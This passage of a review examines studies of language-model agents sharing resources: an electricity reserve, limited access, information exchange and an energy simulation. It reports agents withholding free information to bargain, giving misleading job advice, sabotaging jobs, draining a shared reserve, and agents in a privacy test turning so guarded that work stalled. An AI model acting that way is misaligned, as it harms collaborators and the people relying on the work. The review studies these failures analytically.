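A group cannot take more than this maximum indefinitely. The demand-to-yield ratio is the group's demand divided by rK/4. If the ratio is below 1, the stock can meet the demand indefinitely, provided it starts at a healthy level. If the ratio is above 1, no stock level can sustain the demand, so the group must either cut its use or run the stock down.

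As a made-up example, let K = 100 and r = 0.4. Regrowth then peaks at 10 per round, when the stock is 50. A group that draws 12 per round has a ratio of 1.2.

| Round | Stock at start | Regrowth | Draw | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 12 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 12 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 9.9 | 12 | 43.9 |
| 8 | 34.4 | 9.0 | 12 | 31.4 |
| 12 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 12 | 13.7 |
| 13 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 12 | 6.4 |
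| 14 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 8.8 (all that is left) | 0 |

For the first few rounds, the stock shrinks by only about 2 per round, and regrowth hardly changes. But each loss reduces later regrowth, so the decline speeds up, and by round 13 the stock is losing more than 7 per round. Waiting also increases the cut needed to stop the decline. A draw of 10 would have kept the stock at 50 indefinitely, but after five rounds of drawing 12, the stock has fallen to 39.5 and regrows by less than 10, so even a draw of 10 leads to collapse.

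### Four households and one reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used this mathematics to build a shared electricity store in *Draining the Energy Commons*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes the real-world risk they had in mind, using the example of agents that manage power or water. Each agent draws what its own task requires, and together they draw more than a reservoir or a transmission line can sustain.

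Each run had four agents, all copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3). They played households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare each day and needs 10 at night, so it falls 2.75 short, and the four together fall 11 short. They can draw on a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest.

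During the day, the reserve regrows, and each agent divides its surplus between its own battery and the reserve. At night, each agent can switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand, then uses its battery and requests any shortfall from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, each agent gets the same fraction of its request, and the public grid supplies the rest at a high price. Heavy use also wears out the reserve and lowers its capacity.

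The prompt told each agent to maintain "your own operational continuity for as long as the run lasts". It explained that the reserve was limited and that draining it would reduce future capacity for everyone, "including you". It contained no request to protect the reserve or help other agents. The agents could not send messages or see what the others had done, and they didn't know that the run would stop after 24 rounds. The form had a line for contributing to the reserve, so the test falls between the second and third steps of the spontaneity scale.

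Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the growth rate, which raised the demand-to-yield ratio from 0.8 to 1.2. They measured the damage as a "reserve gap", the average shortfall below half capacity. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and a gap of 0.5 means it was on average 50% below it.

| Demand-to-yield ratio | Largest possible regrowth (kWh per round) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
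|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The jump above 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each figure is the average of ten runs, and for every model, all ten runs at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than any of the ten at 1.0. Only one of the 184,756 ways to split twenty runs into two groups of ten puts the ten largest gaps in the scarce group, so an exact permutation test gives p = 1/184,756, or about 0.000005. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made nine such comparisons. After the Holm correction, which guards against false positives across multiple tests, the largest p-value was still below 0.00005.

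So scarcity was enough to cause collapse, without any malice. The agents' goal, instructions and demand stayed the same throughout, but they maintained the reserve when regrowth was adequate and drained it when regrowth was slightly too low. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve became effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. In the first 12 rounds, the GPT-5.4-mini agents requested only 4% more than the largest possible regrowth, yet their reserve ran out in all ten runs.

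A small cut in demand would have prevented this. At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeded the largest regrowth by 1.83 kWh per round, or 0.46 kWh per household. Each household could have eliminated its share of the excess by switching off about 15% of its flexible demand, plus a little more to allow for wear.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the outcome "self-defeating" because the agents that drained the reserve were the ones who needed it later. That is right if the game continues, but less clear within the 24 rounds they observed. In their scoring, a kWh from the grid costs 1 and a kWh switched off costs half as much. Keeping the reserve at half capacity for 24 rounds would have cost the group roughly 22. The groups that drained it paid between 17 and 40 on average for grid electricity, plus the cost of whatever they switched off. For GPT-5.4-mini, at the low end, draining the reserve may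 have cost no more than conserving it.

The comparison changes after the collapse because an empty reserve doesn't regrow. The group then has to cover the full 11 kWh some other way each round, unless it gives up some of its surplus to restart the reserve. Switching everything off brings the smallest loss, but that is still 5.5 per round, compared with 0.9 for careful use. The agents had been told to keep going for as long as the run lasted, and they had no reason to think it was about to end.

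Two further checks support the main result. Faster regrowth combined with higher demand, again at a ratio of 1.2, led to even larger gaps of 0.63 to 0.72, so slow recovery wasn't the cause. More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while the gaps for GPT and Grok did not change significantly. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, low-cost models, and the Gemini result suggests that stronger models might do better.

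### Self-interest with and without patience

A collapse like this could mean that self-interested users always ruin a shared resource. To test this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what ideal users would have done in the same world, without any language model.

The first calculation, the social planner, searches for the one policy that gives the four households the best total result. At every ratio, that policy kept the reserve at or above half capacity, which shows that the depletion was avoidable.

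In the second calculation, open access, each household pursues only its own interest. The calculation searches for a set of policies in which no household can do noticeably better by changing only its own. The result depends on how patient the households are. The calculation represents patience with a discount factor, γ, which multiplies the value of an outcome once for each round of delay. An outcome ten rounds away counts for about 60% of its full value if γ is 0.95, and about 35% if γ is 0.90.

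| Weight on later rounds (γ) | Reserve gap at ratio 1.1 | Reserve gap at ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Selfish users with enough patience would have sustained the reserve, because each would hold back in order to have electricity later. They need no goodwill. Nor do they need the threat of retaliation, which the calculation rules out by giving every household a fixed policy that can't respond to what others do. γ is similar to w, the chance of meeting again in the reciprocity condition, because both determine how much the future counts.

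Grok-4.3's gaps of 0.355 and 0.576 almost match those of selfish users with γ at 0.90, and the other two models' gaps correspond to γ between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behaved "like impatient optimisers", but they say that this describes the course of the reserve, not a process inside the models. Poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth would have produced the same pattern. The comparison fits less well in the fast-regrowth test, where even users with γ at 0.90 would have had a gap of 0.193, far smaller than any model's.

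The calculations consider only policies that draw, switch off and contribute constant fractions, and the search for an equilibrium is approximate. They also assume that the game never ends, while the agents played 24 rounds. A different scoring rule could shift the threshold for γ. These limits do not affect the observation that the reserves emptied, but they mean that the threshold for "patient enough" depends on the model of users and may not hold elsewhere.

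This result is awkward for ecological alignment because good incentives have little effect on agents that don't work out what the incentives are. The agents drained the reserve even though the prompt warned them about the damage and restraint was better for each agent, as well as for the group, over a long enough period.

### What the ban on communication limits

The agents in the energy study were more isolated than most real users of a shared resource. They couldn't negotiate agreements or find out who had broken one. The prompt showed only the current state of the reserve, so an agent that saw 24 kWh couldn't tell whether the reserve was falling or recovering. Agents also had no record of past rounds, so they couldn't practise direct reciprocity by rewarding restraint or punishing excess.

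The results therefore concern agents that have to coordinate unaided. In GovSim, agents overused the resource less when they could talk to each other. Groups that also elected a leader did better still, surviving more than twice as long in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026). The households might have saved their reserve if they had been able to agree on a limit.

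But the silence doesn't explain everything. The same silent agents managed the reserve well when demand did not exceed regrowth, and Rehm's agents could talk every round, yet all five survived only 5% of the time in the shrinking lake. Conversation seems to help agents find a limit that everyone can accept, but it helps less when any workable limit requires them to save in advance or go without.

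Agents that cannot communicate can also do better when prompted to reason differently. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication and compared two prompts. The first had each agent predict what the others would do and respond. The second had each agent work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, then take the share belonging to its own role. The group's total gain rose from 207 with the first prompt to 400 with the second. The agents could coordinate without messages because copies of one model that look at the same facts tend to arrive at the same division.

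That similarity can also work against a group. In a separate test by Yuan and colleagues, a target counted only if exactly one agent chose it. Identical agents kept choosing the same target, and after each collision they all switched in the same way and collided again. Agents in a fishery can all do the same sensible thing, but they have to act differently from one another when there isn't room for everyone at once.

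### Competing for limited access

The physicist Neil Johnson studied a problem of this second kind in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (March 2026). Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that has room for only some of them, like electric cars heading for a few charging points. If more agents try than there is room for, the system overloads. The resource doesn't regrow or run out, so an overload has no lasting effect on it.

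The agents ran on very small and old language models, with between 124 and 410 million parameters, which Johnson chose to represent software that runs on a device without an internet connection. They don't discuss or explain anything. Each model receives a string of digits showing how many agents tried in recent rounds, and predicts the next digit. From this, the surrounding program calculates the probability, q, that demand will fit within capacity. An agent also has a disposition, p, between 0 and 1, and tries to gain access with probability

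pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. An agent scores a point if it tries and there is room, or if it stays away and the system overloads. Otherwise it loses a point.

Johnson compared five populations of increasing sophistication. In the simplest, identical agents decided independently at random. The others added learning, a mixture of different models, or both, and agents in the most elaborate population could also form "tribes" with others of similar disposition. The most sophisticated populations almost never overloaded the system when there was room for more than about half of the agents, but the simplest population did best when there was room for fewer. Identical agents that learned did worst, because they tended to all make the same choice.

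The tribes help to explain why the result changes at about one half. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A whole group can use the system at the same time without overloading it when there is room for four agents, but not when there is room for two. Splitting into tribes was still better than forming one large herd. At a capacity of two, it reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points compared with a similar population without tribes.

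These tribes were not self-organised in any strong sense. Johnson wrote the rules for loyalty and defection into the program around the models, and notes that it is an open question whether such agents would form groups by themselves. Johnson also reports that agents often succeeded individually while the group failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time, although the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. The winners in an overloaded round are the agents that stayed away, so most of those wins must have come from not using the resource.

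The word "intelligence" in the title also needs careful reading. In this study, sophistication means having a mixture of models, learning from rewards and sensing the other agents, none of which is the same as reasoning well. Johnson cites a separate test in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and did worse than the small models, but gives no figures. In GovSim, the more capable models generally did better. These results are compatible, because a stronger model can more easily work out how much everyone should catch, while several copies of it may be no better at deciding which of them should hold back.

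The simplest population also had an advantage largely unrelated to its simplicity, because its agents tried with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Average demand therefore matched capacity from the start. With room for two out of seven, each agent tries two times in seven, and the system overloads in about 32% of rounds. Johnson calculated this probability for the agents from the capacity and the population size, neither of which any agent in the game knew.

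## Sharing information when it costs nothing

In the fishery, an agent could help the group only by catching less, but an agent that shares information still has it afterwards. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut) tests whether agents help when they lose nothing by helping and their instructions tell them to cooperate. When the cost c is zero, the threshold in the reciprocity condition, w ≥ c/b, is also zero, so even a slim chance of meeting again is enough to sustain help.

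### From request to completed task

Ten copies of one model play employees of a fictional company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data", each with a number attached, and every agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four particular pieces and earns $10,000. All the agents are prompted to cooperate and to maximise "the system's overall revenue". A public directory lists who holds what, and agents can take as many actions per turn as they like.

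Suppose agent 4 has to write a forecast and lacks only the Department 3 budget. The directory lists it under agents 3 and 7, so agent 4 asks both. On its turn, agent 7 can send the budget, ignore the request, ask for something in return or send a false number. A false number would halve what agent 4 earns from the task and cost agent 7 nothing. If agent 4 receives the true number, it submits the forecast in the next round, earns $10,000 and gets a new task. Agent 7 keeps its copy and earns nothing from the exchange.

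Each task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks at a time can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted averaged 204, which Yadav and colleagues use as the ceiling.

### How much each model shared

The eight models all date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The figures are averages of five runs. A response rate above 100% means agents also sent pieces nobody had requested.

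| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Requests answered truthfully | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
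| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

GPT-5-mini left more than half of all requests without a truthful answer, DeepSeek-R1 almost half, and o3 about 40%. These rates are approximate. The paper's appendix gives different rates for what seem to be the same runs, including 70.5% for o3-mini and 48.1% for o3.

Withholding information is very harmful here because a task has no value until an agent has all four pieces. If each piece independently arrives with probability 0.6, all four arrive only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. Agents can compensate by asking again or asking another agent, which is presumably how DeepSeek-R1 reached 46% of the ceiling despite its low response rate.

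### Unwilling or unable

A low score could mean that agents refused to help or that they were bad at the job. To distinguish between these, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the program requested every missing piece from every listed holder, and the agents only had to decide whether to reply. They interpreted a low score in this version as unwillingness to share. In the other version, the program answered every request truthfully, so a low score suggested that the agents had trouble asking or submitting.

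| Model | Ordinary runs | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

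*All figures are shares of the ceiling.*

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but asked for information badly. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly whether the program automated its requests or its replies, and worse when it had to make the requests itself. For the strongest sharers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, imperfect requests accounted for most of the gap between their ordinary runs and the ceiling. o3, a more capable model than Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-4.1-mini, showed the opposite pattern. It came close to the ceiling when the program replied on its behalf, but automatic requests didn't help it at all.

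Yadav and colleagues less convincingly put o3-mini and GPT-5-mini in the same category as o3. Both models did much worse with automatic requests, which should have made the work easier. Unwillingness can't fully explain o3-mini's decline, because it had answered nearly every request in ordinary runs. With automatic requests it still answered 76.5%, but it submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces. It may have been overwhelmed by messages, since the program repeated its requests every round. The test doesn't measure willingness alone, since even o3 submitted fewer than half of its ready tasks in this version.

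The agents' notes support the distinction between o3 and o3-mini. Every turn, each agent had to write "private thoughts" explaining its strategy, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip". For o3-mini the figure was 0.1%, although its notes came from runs that averaged only 27.2 tasks, so its output could evidently collapse with almost no sign of deliberate withholding.

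Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it. Still, o3's notes match its behaviour, and o3 is the one clear case of a capable model deliberately withholding free help.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes, one at a time. The first added a short protocol to the prompt, telling agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The second paid agents a $1,000 bonus for each piece they sent. The third hid public system messages, each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, and the board showing every agent's revenue.

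| Model | Tasks in ordinary runs | With protocol | With bonus | With information hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
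| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, and the protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's. Hiding information helped o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini most. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks when information was hidden, but its runs varied so much that the difference could be chance.

Output sometimes rose without more sharing. The protocol explicitly instructed agents to send what others requested, yet o3 answered 56.5% of requests under it, slightly fewer than before. But it submitted 73.3% of its ready tasks, up from 44.6%. With the bonus, o3 answered 68.6% of requests. The bonus led Gemini 2.5 Pro to send more unrequested pieces, which hardly changed its output.

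Developers could also train agents to share. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method called CoSIR. Each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to choose the best option. A program scores both the agents' messages and their private answers, which show whether they used what their teammates told them.

### Why an agent would withhold free help

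Agents may have picked up competitive habits from human writing about offices and deals. Words such as "leverage" and "trade" appeared 27 times per thousand words in o3's notes and 14 times in GPT-5-mini's, but less than once in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) earlier reported a parallel result in economic games, where the reasoning model o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o and lowered cooperation in mixed groups.

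But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 presumably learned from similar writing, and they didn't bargain. The agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* also tended to cooperate in non-zero-sum settings, and this test is also non-zero-sum. If o3 had a competitive habit, later training probably strengthened it or failed to remove it.

The test itself also encouraged bargaining. Yadav et al. write that the environment had no financial framing, but the prompt showed each agent its colleagues' earnings in dollars and warned that agents could alter the numbers they sent. In a sample prompt from round 12, one agent asks another for data, and the other asks what it can get in exchange. Other agents read such messages, and each agent also rereads its own notes, so one offer to trade can influence later rounds. Seven of the eight models completed more tasks when the board and notes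 were hidden, though some gains were tiny. Because this remedy removed several things at once, we can't tell which mattered.

Some agents may have misunderstood the rules. One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But agents keep a copy of any piece they send. The printed instructions call sending a "transfer" and don't appear to state this, though an agent could work it out from its own list afterwards. An agent that expected to lose the piece would have seen a disadvantage in sending it where the experimenters saw none. This can't explain all of o3's behaviour, since keeping a piece for later use is different from withholding it to bargain with.

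Caution about disclosure is a weaker explanation. Department budgets and customer analyses do sound confidential, and the search of the agents' notes could have missed this motive because it had no category for confidentiality. In *PAC-BENCH*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents working under explicit privacy rules often became too guarded. In about 35% of sampled cases, they were so vague that the work stalled. But agents' privacy scores fell by 12.2 points when the prompt didn't tell them to protect privacy, which suggests that caution is not their default.

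Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at sharing in the zero-cost test, but it also leaked sensitive information in 56% of cases in *MAGPIE* (2025), another privacy test. So its readiness to share may not depend much on whether sharing is appropriate.

For o3, the most likely explanation is a tendency to bargain, in a setting that encouraged it. A mistaken belief that sending information meant giving something up may have reinforced this tendency. A whole group could end up with nothing if, for example, ten copies of one model all waited for another to send first.

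### Whether stronger models help more

Across the eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between tasks completed and general capability, measured by ratings on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The number of tasks completed also depends on both competence and willingness. The results show that a capable model can be unhelpful, but not that capability makes models less cooperative, although the paper's title might suggest it does.

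Other tests also find that individual ability doesn't guarantee good teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes, and many that did well alone did much worse with a partner. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) found that five newer models understood the payoffs almost perfectly but differed widely in whether they would help when doing so lowered their own payoff.

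The most recent test suggests that stronger models share more, with some striking exceptions. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model the same eight hidden mathematical functions to work out. Each agent could test only eight inputs per function and was told to maximise its own score. The prompt mentioned a message board but not the other agents, and posting carried no penalty.

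Models that scored higher when working alone tended to post more. Among OpenAI's models, the average rose from no messages per run for GPT-6 Luna to about 35 for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. Only three of the 13 models gained much from the message board. Gemini 4 Argon gained the most, raising its average score from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1, because its agents planned their tests together before using them up. Agents running on Claude Fable 5.1 mostly posted summaries after finishing their own work, often when no other agent was left to read them.

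Posting on the board could bring useful data in return, so it isn't evidence of generosity. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol kept posting after they had read a colleague's message when the functions were the same for everyone, but soon stopped when the functions were all different.

### Sharing as a default

The ecological claim depends first on agents sharing without being told to. Yadav and colleagues ran a test in which helping took nothing from the giver. They told agents to cooperate and showed them which agent held which information, but some models still left around half of other agents' requests unanswered, while others shared almost everything. Sharing therefore can't be assumed even when it uses none of the giver's energy, and anyone building an environment that relies on it would have to test the particular model first.

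Willing agents can also fail to share information. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of agents a decision to make, such as where to send people in an emergency. The facts they all knew favoured a wrong answer, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked. The agents had no directory and did not know that the others had been told different things. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

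When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. The agents could use the missing facts but hadn't realised that others needed them. A milder rule, under which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason to doubt the leading option, raised accuracy to 80%. Merely asking agents to share all their information was less effective, bringing accuracy to 46.7% on a separate set of three tasks.

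Agents do sometimes share without being told to. Eichhorn and colleagues' strongest communicators did so, as did the agents on the unsanctioned message board that METR investigated, though in both cases the agents had something to gain from one another. The bonus for o3 also gives some support to the second link, that agents will share more in an environment that rewards it. But even at $1,000 for each piece sent, o3 left nearly a third of requests unanswered.

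## Donating energy when thinking costs energy: the Energy Society

In the previous test, agents lost nothing by passing on information. In *The Energy Society*, a simulation from July 2026, everything an agent does uses energy, even working out whether to help. Five agents, each running on a different small open model, play for 30 rounds. An agent stops when its energy reaches zero, and it can start again only if another agent donates energy to it.

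### What thinking costs

Each round offers twelve exam questions, called jobs. Four are easy, four medium and four hard, and a correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, respectively. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same question split the reward. Every active agent first recommends an action for each agent in the group, including itself. Each then chooses to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle for 10 units.

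Agents pay for each token they generate, a token being a word or part of one. The cost of a call to the model is

C = k·T·S^α,

where T is the number of tokens, S is the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers it learned in training), k is 0.015 and α is 0.5. An exponent of 0.5 means a square root, so 1,000 tokens cost a size-4 model 0.015 × 1,000 × 2 = 30 units and a size-9 model 0.015 × 1,000 × 3 = 45. The reward for an easy question pays for about 6,700 tokens from the smaller model and 4,400 from the larger one.

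The researchers also ran a version with no size penalty. Setting α to zero makes S^α equal to 1, so every model uses 15 units of energy per 1,000 tokens. Dividing each agent's average energy use by its rate per 1,000 tokens gives a good estimate of how much it wrote. The figures below are for agents told to maximise their own energy.

| Model | Size | Price per 1,000 tokens | Tokens per round at that price | Tokens per round at a price of 15 |
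|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30 | 4,230 | 4,370 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30 | 3,470 | 3,660 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30 | 4,670 | 4,730 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 42.4 | 7,780 | 7,650 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 45 | 10,020 | 10,220 |

When the cost per token doubled or tripled, no model's output changed by more than about 5%, even though the prompt stated the cost. The higher cost shut down the wordier agents without making them write less, which is discouraging for a proposal that relies on costs to shape behaviour. Larger models may be better at budgeting.

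### Two goals

All the agents were told to stay active. Those in the competitive setting were also told to maximise their own energy, while those in the cooperative setting were told to maximise "the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined". The rules were otherwise the same. The researchers ran each setting five times, with the same five random seeds so that both settings had the same questions.

In the table, efficiency is the energy an agent earned from jobs divided by the energy it spent.

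| Model | Active rounds, own goal | Efficiency, own goal | Active rounds, group goal | Efficiency, group goal | Donations as share of actions, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 1.39 | 23.8 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 0.91 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 1.42 | 28.8 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 0.55 | 19.2 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 0.38 | 10.4 | 0.36 | 0% |

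Under the individual goal, where each agent pursued its own energy, no agent donated. The two larger models ran out of energy every time, and the three smaller ones left them shut down. Under the group goal, the two larger models received 59 donations over the five runs, while no other agent received more than three. Some donors then shut down themselves. Gemma did so in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one, though neither ever shut down under the individual goal.

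The donations did little for the group. The five agents were active for a combined 109 of a possible 150 rounds under the individual goal and 112 under the group goal. The two larger models each received about six donations per run and stayed active for about five rounds longer, so each donation added roughly one round.

These donations probably also lowered the total energy the agents were supposed to maximise. The donor gave up a round in which it could have attempted a job, and the recipient then earned back less than half of what it spent. An agent that cared only about the total would usually have left the larger models switched off. The researchers suggest that the donors were trying to preserve the group's capacity to earn. The prompt showed each agent's size, so donors may have assumed that bigger models earned more, although it also showed those models' recent results.

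Part of the donors' drop in efficiency comes from the measure, which appears to count a gift as energy spent. Job choice also contributed, because Nemotron attempted more hard questions under the group goal and got most of them wrong. Across all the experiments, the group goal raised the share of hard questions among Nemotron's attempts by 18 percentage points and lowered it for the two larger models by 7 to 8. Agents may take more risks when others can make up for a failure.

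### Less talk, less memory, fewer jobs

The other variants each changed one part of the simulation.

| Version | Combined active rounds, own goal | Combined active rounds, group goal | Gemma's donations, group goal | Hard jobs, own goal | Hard jobs, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 109 | 112 | 29% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| No size penalty | 150 | 150 | 0% | 38.0% | 43.9% |
| No discussion | 133 | 143 | 13% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
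| No memory | 117 | 116 | 16% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| Six jobs instead of twelve | 106 | 108 | 24% | 32.8% | 38.9% |

*Active rounds are out of 150. Donations are a share of Gemma's actions, and hard jobs a share of all attempted jobs.*

Without the size penalty, no agent ran out of energy and none donated, even with the group goal. Agents used donations to restart others and did not otherwise equalise energy across the group.

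Discussion helped agents avoid choosing the same job. When the researchers removed it, clashes per run rose from 12.8 to 21.0 under the individual goal and from 8.6 to 21.4 under the group goal. Yet the agents stayed active for longer, because discussion had used more energy than it saved. Under the individual goal, Qwen3.5-9B used half as much energy per round without it.

Agents without memory of earlier rounds attempted far more hard questions, presumably because they could not see how often they had failed. Cutting the jobs to six had less effect than the researchers expected, and the three smaller models still lasted all 30 rounds under the individual goal. But six jobs are enough for five agents to have one each, so the scarcity was mild. Gemma fared worst under the group goal, where it kept donating and shut down in three of the five runs.

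In another variant, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that nobody earned anything from it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total, and only under the individual goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill, because an agent that sabotaged a job gave up its chance to attempt one that round. There were also more jobs than agents, so an agent had little to gain from ruining a rival's job.

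Giving bad advice was an easier way to compete, since agents had to make recommendations anyway. Agents pursuing their own energy more often recommended one job to several others while choosing a different one for themselves. If the others followed the advice and succeeded, they had to split the reward. Some agents with this individual goal also asked for donations, with almost no success. Poor planning could explain some of the overlapping recommendations, but not why they were more common under the individual goal.

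### Generosity on instruction

The donations are weak evidence of spontaneous cooperation because they appeared when the researchers changed the instructions. The cooperative setting is close to the first step of the spontaneity scale, where cooperation is the stated goal, because agents were given a group goal. The competitive setting is at the second step because donating was a listed action but the goal did not favour it. In that setting, agents made no donations in the baseline and only one or two in some variants.

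The instruction doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because it asked for a high energy total and they responded by rescuing one another. They seem to have interpreted "maximise the group's energy" as "look after the group". Rehm found a similar combination of instruction and need in the voting experiment, where the sentence about duty to the community had almost no effect when fish were plentiful.

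An agent can also shut itself down without meaning to make a sacrifice. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, gave agents a reserve of 50 units and deducted 20 in each of eight periods. To last, an agent had to withdraw an average of (160 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period from what the prompt described as a shared stock. Depending on the model, 22% to 32% of the agents withdrew too little and ran out. Withdrawing less helped nobody, because the program granted every request in full and one agent's withdrawals did not affect another's survival. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents were following a familiar script about sharing, though they acknowledge other possible explanations. Gemma may likewise have shut down because it misjudged how much energy it would need for the next round.

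The difference in shutdowns could also be due to chance. For Gemma, shutdowns in two of five runs against none of five gives p ≈ 0.44 on Fisher's exact test. Pooling the baseline with the versions that had no discussion, no memory or fewer jobs gives 8 shutdowns in 20 runs under the group goal and 1 in 20 under the individual goal, or p ≈ 0.02. This result somewhat overstates the evidence because the runs reuse the same five seeds. The findings about model size are also uncertain because there were only two larger models, both from the Qwen family.

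Better evidence of unrequested help comes from stronger models. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), an agent ran computing jobs in a queue with just enough capacity for it to meet a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could make progress only if the first gave up some of its places. The first agent was not asked to do this, but all five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, sometimes did. Grok 4.3 was the most willing.

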